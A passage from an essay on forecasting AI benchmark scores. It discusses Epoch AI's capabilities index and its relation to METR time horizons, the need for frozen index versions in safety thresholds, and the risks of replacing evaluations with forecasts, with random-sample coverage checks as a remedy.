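How much this objection matters again depends on the decision. It does not affect using an index to fill in a table or choose a model, because the predicted scores and rankings stay the same. It does weaken claims that progress has doubled in speed. Epoch AI's answer is least convincing there, because changes in slope depend on the index's steps being equal. Epoch AI itself warns that other quantities need not be linear in index points. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady rise of 14 points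 a year corresponds to a sevenfold increase in the time horizon every year, so linear growth in the index is exponential growth in the time horizon.

A limit on the index would also need to specify a frozen version of it. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's value can shift when results for other models are added. Epoch AI may also revise the two reference points. A model at 159 could therefore cross a limit of 160 without taking another test. The published intervals don't include these changes, because they describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values have no uncertainty by construction. A limit stated as a score on named benchmarks would avoid this problem, but it would work only until the benchmarks became too easy.

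### Triage and substitution

Forecasts can help evaluators even when they don't replace any tests. An evaluator with two weeks and 40 possible benchmarks can start with those where the forecast is close to a threshold or has a wide prediction interval. Forecasts can also give developers time to prepare a test and safeguards, if a model's pretraining loss or a few quick probes of a checkpoint suggest that it will be near a safety threshold. Even a rough forecast is useful at this stage, because a false alarm only wastes some preparation.

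A forecast also makes the eventual result more informative. A score of 80% may look unremarkable on its own, but if the forecast was 50%, the gap needs explaining. The model may have a new ability, its training data may have included the answers, or somebody may have made a mistake in the test. Evaluators can notice such surprises only if they run the benchmark.

Replacing tests with forecasts is riskier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark may still be needed even if its scores are predictable. Running it can show where a model fails, whether the model may have seen the test data, and how it performs on new kinds of data. The results also influence what developers improve. A predicted score of 72% provides none of this because there are no answers to examine.

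Replacing evaluations with forecasts also removes the recent scores that forecasts depend on. If evaluators stop running a benchmark because its scores are predictable, it will soon have scores only for old models, and the predictions will get worse. Nobody will notice, because there will be no new scores to compare them with. Adding the predictions to the table of scores would hide the problem, since the method would then be checked against its own output.

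Evaluators could reduce this risk by running a random sample of the tests they would otherwise skip. Suppose they check 20 forecasts, each for a different model, and count how many true scores fall outside their 90% intervals. If the intervals do cover 90% of true scores, the chance that five or more fall outside is about 4%. If coverage has fallen to 73%, that chance is about 66%. The sample has to be random because evaluators who check only the forecasts they doubt will learn nothing about the others.
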